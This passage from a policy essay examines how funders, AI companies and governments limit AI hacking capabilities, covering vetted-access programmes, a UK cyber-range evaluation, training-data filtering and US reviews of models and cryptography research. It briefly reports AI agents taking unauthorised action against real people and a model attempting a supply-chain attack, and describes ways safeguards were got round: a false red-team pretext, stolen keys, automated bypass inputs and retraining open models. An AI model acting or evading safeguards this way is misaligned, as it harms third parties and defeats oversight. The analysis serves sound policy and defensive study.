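- how other researchers will get controlled access, who will authorise it and how the project will prevent unauthorised copying;
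- where the data came from, and whether it is real or synthetic.

OpenAI asks how applicants will share their results, while NSF also asks how they will stop data from reaching the wrong people. NSF's instructions cover datasets, software and hardware but do not mention trained models, so a group could plan carefully for its logs and overlook a model that had memorised parts of them.

### Manifund and DARPA

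Some funders publish almost no conditions. Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, has public grant pages. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer, sought $32,000 to move into AI safety research. *Measuring attack selection as an emergent capability* was a request for up to about $41,000, partly to measure how well AI models can hack.

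Joel Becker, a donor who had worked at the AI evaluation organisation METR, funded the first request in full, mainly because METR colleagues were unusually excited about Peters's work. Neither Becker nor Peters mentions a condition on release or misuse on either page.

The grants helped establish a research group, Lyptus Research, and led to a published study. The group used METR's "time horizon" method, in which a model with a three-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a human expert three hours. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The best models tested, from early 2026, had a horizon of about three hours. One of them reached 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process five times as much text. Horizons had doubled every 5.7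 months since 2024.

Lyptus put all its data online. The release probably did little to help attackers, because Peters had planned to draw on existing benchmarks such as *CVE-Bench*, and measuring hacking ability does not teach anyone to hack. Peters also had a more sensitive idea, which was to test whether models can recognise when circumstances favour an attacker. A model might learn a similar skill from endpoint logs. That work was never finished, but no condition on the public grant pages would have governed its release if it had been.

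The Lyptus result also matters for longer grants. If horizons kept doubling every 5.7 months, they would grow about fourfold during a one-year grant and more than 300-fold during a four-year one. The trend is not reliable over four years, but a release plan that was sensible at the start of a grant could be out of date by the end. None of these funders' published rules require grantees to review their release plans as models improve.

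The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds much larger projects. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team leads $6.89 million DARPA grant to train cyber agents* describes a four-year project with the University of Virginia and the defence contractor Leidos. The team will model small and medium-sized networks and train agents to defend them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and reward. It hopes eventually to protect networks of thousands of machines. Vanderbilt does not say whether the team will release the agents, the simulated networks or any data.

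The project appears to belong to DARPA's CASTLE programme, which has the same aim. At the programme's launch, DARPA (2022) said it wanted open-source software to help defenders anticipate which weaknesses an attacker might exploit. According to DARPA's *CASTLE*, the agency also plans to publish datasets generated by the software, as benchmarks that will outlast the programme. Neither announcement discusses misuse, although DARPA may set conditions in its contracts.

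DARPA's simulated data would not expose a real victim, but the software could be more sensitive than the data. Researchers need simulated attacks to train a defender, and the Vanderbilt team also wants its environment to support the search for vulnerabilities. Someone with a copy of the software might be able to use it to train an attacker instead, by rewarding that side.

### An application to predict attackers' next steps

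Suppose a university group wants to label endpoint logs from past intrusions at 40 consenting hospitals and train a model on them to predict an intruder's next step. The group plans to remove names and passwords, then publish the labelled logs and the model.

| Question | OpenAI | AI Safety Fund, 2024 call | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the project fit? | Yes, it closely matches a suggested project | Only if it also evaluates leading general-purpose models | Probably, since predicting attacks is a listed topic |
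| Must the group explain how it will protect the logs? | The form has no such question | Yes | Yes, including any ethics approval it will seek |
| Must it plan for unexpected findings? | The form has no such question | Yes | Not specifically |
| What happens to the results? | Priority for a clear plan to share them as widely as possible | Open release preferred, with limits if justified | Controlled access to data is part of the plan |

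OpenAI's rules would give the group a reason to publish everything, because a clear plan for wide sharing improves its chances of funding. The group could include a section on misuse, but the rules don't require one, so a competing applicant could leave it out. If the group used its credits to label the logs with OpenAI's models, it would have to send the hospitals' records to an outside company.

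Removing names and passwords might not be enough to protect the training data. One of OpenAI's earlier grantees, a laboratory at Dartmouth College, studies attacks that reconstruct a model's private training data from its answers. The group could test its model for such leaks before releasing it, but OpenAI's published rules would not require the test.

The AI Safety Fund's call supported work on frontier models, so the group's small specialised predictor would not have qualified by itself. To qualify, the group could have proposed an uplift study in a replica of a hospital network, comparing testers who used a leading model alone, testers who used the same model plus the predictor, and testers who used an expert's advice.

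This version looks more offensive, since people would use the predictor to attack. Researchers still dispute how much a prediction helps an attacker, so this version would also produce the evidence the group needs to decide whether to publish the predictor. If the predictor greatly helped attackers, the group could publish the results and its labelling method but share the logs and model only with vetted researchers.

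The fund's requirement to plan for unexpected findings would also apply here. While labelling old logs, the group might find signs that an intruder still had access to one of the hospitals. It should decide in advance who will contact the hospital, and how quickly.

NSF's plan would make the group think most carefully about the logs. The group might then decide to give other researchers controlled access to them instead of offering a public download, and to record which labels came from people and which from a language model. It would have to decide separately what to do with the trained predictor.

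### What the offensive and defensive labels miss

The labels describe a project's purpose, but the risk depends largely on what leaves the laboratory. A second group might train an attack agent on staged intrusions, keep it on an isolated network and publish only its success rate. OpenAI's exclusion would probably rule out this project, while its rules favoured the hospital project. Yet an intruder could download the hospital group's predictor and labelled logs, but could get only the success rate from the attack project.

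A project's purpose still matters, because a thief or a dishonest employee could misuse an attack agent that its makers never planned to release. The exclusion is easy to apply in clear cases. OpenAI says it received thousands of applications in earlier rounds, and it could not have investigated how each one might be misused. A short rule against directly funding new attack tools is a reasonable first filter.

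OpenAI's exclusion works badly as the only filter. OpenAI could keep it and add the AI Safety Fund's questions about sensitive data, unexpected findings and limits on release, at least for projects that produce attack data or trained models. Applicants could answer in a page. The change would also remove the pressure on them to promise the widest possible sharing before anyone knows what the project will produce.

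Even good conditions would bind only researchers who need the money. Peters put the cost of the published Lyptus work at about $70,000, which a company or a wealthy donor could easily cover. A funder also has less influence once the grant ends. It can refuse a grantee's next application, but it cannot recall a dataset that other people have already downloaded, and those people never agreed to its conditions.

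## Vetted access and open-weight models

A funder's conditions bind only the researchers it pays, but an AI company that keeps a model on its own servers can set conditions for every user and cut off anyone who breaks them. Anthropic and OpenAI now verify the identities of security professionals, then give them help with hacking that the companies' public models refuse. Nobody can vet the users of an open-weight model after its release, so the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

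### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning.

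Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, CrowdStrike, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They could use it to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to fix as much as possible first. By June the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

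Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion in August, along with $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers secure their software. On 6 October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and began moving Glasswing's members into the top one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms:

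| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations with a professional red team | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking flaws | Authorised break-ins, building exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
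| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. A company's own red team must show that the company has a serious security programme and that the testers have recognised certificates, published work or a recent test report. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government.

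These checks make a common pretext harder to use. The intruder whose malware laboratory Sophos found had told Claude that the project was a red-team framework, which was easy to say. An applicant for Red Team Access has to support that claim with documents. A patient criminal or state-backed group could still set up a front company and wait a year. In-house teams also confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, and Anthropic presumably has to take their word for most targets.

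Stolen accounts are another way around vetting. The activist in Anthropic's September report used other people's stolen keys to AI services for a month. Approved organisations must now replace such keys at least every seven days, so a stolen one soon stops working. From 15 December, Defense Access will ban long-lived keys. Every tier also prohibits activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

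Anthropic stores data from programme members to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. A company that wants help responding to an intrusion may therefore have to leave a copy of its sensitive telemetry with an outside provider. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI aimed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this scale with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview.

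Individuals who pass an automated identity check can use OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer refusals for work such as security education and research into software flaws. People and teams who provide further proof that they are defenders can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. It can also analyse a finished program without the source code, which helps analysts examine suspected malware but could also help intruders look for flaws in commercial software. OpenAI first gave this model to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI may restrict use by customers who want it to keep no records of their activity, or who reach the model through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do.

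OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains why the company chose wide access. OpenAI does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers clear criteria that software can increasingly apply. It also argues that the risk depends on the user and the safeguards as well as on the model.

OpenAI kept this structure for later models. It described three levels for GPT-5.5: the standard model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised authorised work. In August it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

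The two companies' programmes have grown more alike. Anthropic now accepts individuals and aims to answer them within two days, while OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for users who pass stricter checks.

### What the restricted models can do

On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how well OpenAI's latest models attack when their hacking safeguards are off. AISI had spent five months building a practice network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in its earlier practice networks, but not in this one. The agents received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems.

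| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The models also developed their own methods and tools during the attacks, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company until Mythos Preview did so in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

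Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of twelve straight successes (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). All the runs also took place on the same network, so the result is repeatable there, but it may not hold on other networks.

AISI acknowledged that several of the test conditions favoured the attacker, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The software updates dated from before September, one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also much smaller and tidier than most companies' networks. But AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the models' results.

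No human or AI defender investigated what the network's automated endpoint protection detected, which is the test's most important gap for a company that relies on EDR. The results therefore show little about whether a blue team reading the telemetry would have caught the models in time. The median run lasted 15 hours, so a well-staffed team would have had a reasonable chance.

The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy resembles the second criterion. In August, OpenAI had delayed Astra's release because of its hacking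 ability.

Anthropic had withheld the whole of Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra publicly in November and relies on safeguards to block a dangerous part of what it can do. This difference matters if somebody gets around the safeguards. In February AISI described an automated method of producing inputs that bypass the protections of even the best-defended systems. The companies may since have blocked the method, but it shows why they also monitor use.

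AISI's test did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. It does set a high standard for specialised attack models such as CrowdStrike's Red Tempest, which would have to beat a general-purpose model like GPT-6.2 Astra, or match it more cheaply, to show that endpoint telemetry added something.

Vetting users does not guarantee that the model will follow their instructions. AISI would pass almost any identity check, yet during a hacking evaluation there, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through its suppliers. These incidents suggest that even approved users need strong isolation for the agent and a way to stop it.

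### Refused requests

Many defenders complain that the safeguards block their work. In August Axios reported high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns even approved users that its safeguards may block tasks their tier allows.

A model given only the request cannot reliably distinguish a security tester from a criminal. Vetting provides information about the user, but only if they have already applied. After the break-in at Hugging Face, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack records, even a two-day wait for approval would have been a serious delay. Security teams would benefit from applying before an emergency, but small organisations with no security staff are the least likely to do so.

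Unpredictable refusals may do more harm than consistent ones. A testing firm can plan around a model that never builds exploits. If the model helps with the first half of a job and then refuses to continue, the firm has wasted time and still needs another tool.

The companies knowingly accept that their safeguards will block some legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios in June that the company was being conservative at the launch of its public model Fable 5, and that some legitimate security work might get diverted from it. This caution is sensible for a new model whose abilities nobody fully understands yet, because wrongly approving a request could do much more harm than delaying a legitimate tester. It becomes harder to justify once attackers can get similar help elsewhere, because the refusals then protect fewer people but hinder defenders as much as before.

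### Who decides which defenders get access

Vetted access also gives a few companies power over the rest of the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A vendor that gets such a model early can find flaws that its competitors miss and advertise that it found them.

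The organisations that benefited first were already powerful. Three of Glasswing's founding partners, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Broadcom, had early access to one of the strongest general models and also have large private collections of endpoint telemetry, which few others can get. CrowdStrike also decides who may use Red Tempest by itself through Project QuiltWorks.

Anthropic's terms restrict how security firms can use the programme's models for their clients. A firm needs separate approval for each service, its staff must review the results, and its clients may not use the model directly. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own requests. These rules keep unvetted people away from the models, but they also let Anthropic decide which security products can be built on them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion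 if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The US government's role in Specialized Access could also affect security work in other countries. A firm that tests a European power grid, for example, may need approval from an American company that consults US officials. Less sensitive defensive work does not require this tier.

Both companies have tried to address the worry about power. OpenAI wants objective criteria so that it does not have to choose among defenders arbitrarily, and Anthropic now publishes detailed ones. Clear criteria make favouritism harder, but they still exclude capable people who lack the required credentials. An independent researcher who builds attack tools for authorised tests can get only Defense Access from Anthropic, however good their record. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually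 be best suited to run such large security projects. That body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, though it would need enough technical staff to answer them quickly.

### Saxe's case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the companies restrict their models far too much. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers and defenders can use the same model, so the advantage goes to whichever side adopts it faster and uses it better. In his view, defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, which lets them check it with AI before releasing it. He adds that skilled teams of attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so defenders have more to gain from AI.

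Saxe then argues that restricting closed models does little to stop attackers. They can use open-weight models, which trail closed ones by only a few months, and retrain them to remove the safeguards. Attackers therefore have little reason to rely on a closed model whose owner watches for abuse. He concludes that companies should make their strongest hacking abilities widely available in closed models, monitor how people use them and respond quickly to abuse.

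Anthropic's September report, published after Saxe wrote, gives mixed support. Spies and criminals relied on a closed model even though Anthropic was monitoring it. Anthropic eventually found and disrupted them, which is the kind of response Saxe wants. But a company that reviews a suspicious account the next morning may be too late if an attack takes 15 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Saxe also pointed out that AI had so far mostly improved existing attack methods and had not caused a crisis. That was still broadly true of the attacks in Anthropic's report. The Zero Energy results make past attacks a weaker guide to future ones, because the models devised their own methods against a network with few of the usual mistakes. Saxe's advice to use AI to fix old weaknesses, such as unpatched software and excessive permissions, is still good and would have helped most of the known victims.

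His claim about open-weight models needs some qualification. AISI warned that its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. Vetted access would then have given defenders less than a year, which is useful only if they spend it fixing vulnerabilities.

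Saxe wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models too. He accepts that attackers would use them unseen, but he is more worried about Chinese models running commands on servers throughout the democracies. Stopping the spread of these abilities would also require more cooperation between the US and China than he thinks possible. Saxe doesn't quantify either danger, so his view that dependence on China is much more dangerous is an opinion. The responders at Hugging Face had to turn to an open-weight model, which supports his case.

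A developer might reduce the danger by releasing an open-weight model that knows less about attacks. Moonshot has tried this.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability in July 2026. Moonshot announced the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately reduced the new model's ability to attack, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking.

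Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing the weights. Someone with a copy can often train away a model's refusals, but there should be less hacking ability to recover if the model was never trained on the material. The method also needs no application forms or monitoring, so it can work for a model that anyone can download.

Removing the material cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The restricted model failed twice as often (19% against 9.5%), but it still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. The removal therefore took away only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the new version would otherwise have gained.

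Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the removed material. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot gave the model much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Practice at programming and solving long problems probably also made it better at writing exploits. Zhuo and colleagues predicted this when they argued that removing attack code leaves a model with the general skills an attack needs.

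Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may have had a similar cause. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that such answers would have contained few examples of hacking, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attack requests. If this explains K3's weakness, K3.1 Pro overcame most of the disadvantage within three months.

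The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer left out attack material from the beginning. K3.1 Pro shares K3's base and differs mainly in its later training, so it may have kept whatever the base had learned about attacks. Removing the material earlier might have a larger effect. AISI reported in October that filtering the initial training data of open-weight protein models reduced dangerous abilities without much harm to other abilities. Hacking may be harder to isolate this way because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

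### Endpoint telemetry and later retraining

Moonshot's result is weak evidence about endpoint telemetry. The company sells general AI models, not endpoint security, so the material it removed probably contained few or no customer logs. According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to reduce the model's ability to write working exploits. Endpoint logs are more likely to teach a model what to do after it has entered a network, which a test of exploit writing would hardly measure.

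Private telemetry might also be harder to replace than the material Moonshot removed. A model with strong programming skills can work out many exploits, but it can't infer from general knowledge which of an intruder's actions a particular security product missed last year. Withholding such records could reduce an attack model's ability by more than the Kimi scores suggest. But it could make little difference if an agent can learn the same things by trial and error after breaking in.

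The 81% score describes K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it. Users can train it further, and public attack material is easy to find. AISI found that the filtering of protein models might not survive such retraining. The same could be true of K3.1 Pro, which already starts from a high level and has less than ten points to recover. CrowdStrike's use of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models shows that further training on security data is already an ordinary commercial practice. Someone who stole an EDR vendor's logs could train K3.1 Pro on them, and neither Moonshot nor the vendor could prevent it.

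Moonshot could measure how hard the removal is to reverse by retraining the released model on the removed material, which it has, and recording how much computing it takes to bring the score back to 90.5%. If that computing cost a few hundred dollars, the removal would deter only casual misuse. If it cost nearly as much as the original training, other developers of open-weight models would have a good reason to copy the method.

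## Government limits on tools and findings

Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own restrictions and can drop them. Governments can impose rules on every company in their territory, including those that would rather release everything. Many governments have controlled exports of some hacking tools since 2013. In 2026 the US government also began to hold back AI models and, reportedly, research that could produce dangerous findings.

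### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of conventional weapons and dual-use technology. Its members keep a common list, which each country enforces through its own laws. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the list, after reports that European companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments.

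The list defines intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes data, alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, but not the software itself. "Technology" includes technical information such as an explanation of how to build an exploit.

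The control on technical information alarmed security researchers. Suppose a researcher in Vienna finds a flaw in an American company's browser and wants to email the company a working exploit so that its engineers can reproduce the problem. On a strict reading of the 2013 text, the email might be an export of controlled technology. The researcher would then have to apply for a licence while the flaw remained unfixed. A company that runs a "bug bounty", which pays people to report flaws, could face the same problem with every foreign participant.

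Happe and colleagues recount that researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors campaigned against the controls from 2015 to 2017. The US declined to adopt the original text, and the members narrowed it. Since December 2017, the controls on technology have exempted information exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. US rules based on the narrower text took effect in 2022. The EU's 2021 export regulation also covers intrusion software, and Happe and colleagues report similar criticism of it.

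These exemptions suit individual flaws better than attack agents. A university that privately sends an agent to a foreign colleague isn't disclosing a flaw, so it might still need a licence. But Wassenaar's general rules exempt software that is already in the public domain, so the university could avoid needing a licence by putting the agent online for everybody, as Dreadnode did with Ares. Export controls can therefore discourage careful sharing of attack agents with a few vetted people while leaving open publication unrestricted.

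### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

No US law requires a licence to release an AI model, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, describes the government's current practice as de facto licensing.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could lawfully have created one only by relying on an existing statute, which the order did not do, or by getting Congress to pass a new law.

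Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped a release another way, by applying export controls, for which it already had legal authority, to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July, almost three weeks later.

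OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, OpenAI said this should not become the long-term norm but was the best way to work towards a wider release.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The piece says outsiders therefore can't tell, for example, which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, or whether companies may still share their models with other governments. British evaluators tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the framework apparently doesn't rule out all such sharing.

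The best argument for the government's approach is that it is fast. Models that can break into well-protected networks arrived before Congress could have written a law about them, and nobody can undo attacks carried out with a released model. A private test could also give the government information that would be unwise to publish, such as which attacks a model is good at.

But that doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret. Knowing which models need a review and how long it should take would help companies and their customers a lot, and attackers only a little. CrowdStrike, for example, uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to find flaws in its customers' software, and would need to plan for the sudden loss of one. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Khan thinks the government dismissed the risks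 for so long that it didn't hire the experts it needed.

Government review of unreleased AI models may go further than the public cases suggest. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, examines these models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain these decisions, and says it isn't entirely clear why the government keeps this work quiet.

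### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography

In December a dispute began over whether the government should also limit what AI companies investigate in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and confirms who sent it.

AI companies had already published some of their cryptographic results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication carried little immediate risk.

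The companies did not publish the findings behind the December dispute. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), but the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics.

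News reports then said that the NSA had also asked the companies to stop their research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the agency's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

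In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those only staff use, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

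The companies said they test models for this ability so that defenders have time to act. They also cited an article from the day before in which the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that when a discovery threatens systems in use, researchers should work with the government and allow time for repairs before disclosing it. She opposes slowing the research itself. People trust modern cryptography largely because experts have spent decades trying to break it in public, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on which products people buy.

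Her distinction does not address one of the government's worries. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and a thief can steal even undisclosed findings. A pause would at least leave less to steal. Better security would address the same worry without stopping the research, but it would have to keep out a state's best hackers.

One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has already used up most of the American lead. The comparison is rough, because the 90-day estimate is for models' general abilities and is weak evidence of how far Chinese researchers have got with these particular problems.

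By 7 December, the NSA was reportedly considering three measures that went beyond a pause: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what customers can do with commercial models, and a first look for itself at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

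Giving the NSA the proposed first look would create a conflict of interest. The agency protects American systems but also breaks other countries' codes, so it could gain from keeping a weakness secret after defenders should have been told. Requiring security clearances would also cause problems because the companies employ many foreign experts. One source said some cryptographers outside the US might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

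Secrecy has already made it harder for others to respond. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian complains that the government has not said which methods are weak. He writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the experts who know have had to promise secrecy, and that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, has published one short statement without technical details. He also told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

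It's uncertain whether the government could impose these limits on a company that refused. The US has classified privately produced research before, under the law on nuclear energy. But the Constitution protects research papers as speech, and courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In the 1990s the US tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed. The companies have cooperated so far, so the question hasn't gone to court.

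The cryptography case is a poor model for most of what a hacking agent finds. Coordinated disclosure already gets most software flaws to a maintainer who can fix them, and giving the government a first look would delay the fixes. A weak encryption method has no single maintainer, and everyone who uses it has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Because replacement is so slow, they have a much better reason to keep the details private than they would with most software flaws.

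### Security research under state AI laws

US states have concentrated on the developers of large models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for people who report flaws, examines ten bills in seven states. By August, four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills generally require large developers to publish a safety plan, reduce the risk of catastrophes and report serious incidents. None creates a new offence for security researchers, but they all lack a "safe harbour", a clause that protects researchers who use an advanced AI model in good faith to test systems they have permission to test.

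The missing clause may seem unimportant because the bills concern disasters. California's law, for instance, covers catastrophic risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test would cause.

disclose.io worries about how developers will comply. A developer can't wait for a billion-dollar attack before acting, so it has to restrict the hacking abilities that might lead to one. Because a request rarely reveals who is asking, refusing is the developer's safest choice, and a legal duty gives it another reason to refuse. disclose.io is careful to call this an inference, since no state law requires such refusals and AI companies were already refusing these requests before the laws existed.

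Depending on how the bills define a cyberattack, they could cover authorised security tests. A Michigan bill refers to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention whether the system's owner agreed. Definitions in California and several other states refer to attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes tests directed by a person but could include an agent running an authorised test by itself. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access without permission, or beyond the permission given, so an authorised test doesn't count as one.

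disclose.io wants other states to copy Connecticut's definition. It also proposes adding a sentence that no developer has to refuse, restrict or monitor good-faith research on systems the user may test. This would not oblige a developer to help anyone, but its lawyers could point to the sentence when an auditor asked why the model answers questions about hacking. The proposal seems sensible, though it would help most if developers could check a user's claim to have permission. Vetted-access programmes do some of that checking, and disclose.io wants their criteria to leave room for independent researchers without an institution behind them.

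Federal law offers researchers limited protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, over good-faith security research. This is a charging policy, so researchers can't rely on it as a legal right. Researchers also have an exemption from the copyright law against bypassing digital locks, but it doesn't protect them under other laws.

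### Which limits would reach a model trained on telemetry

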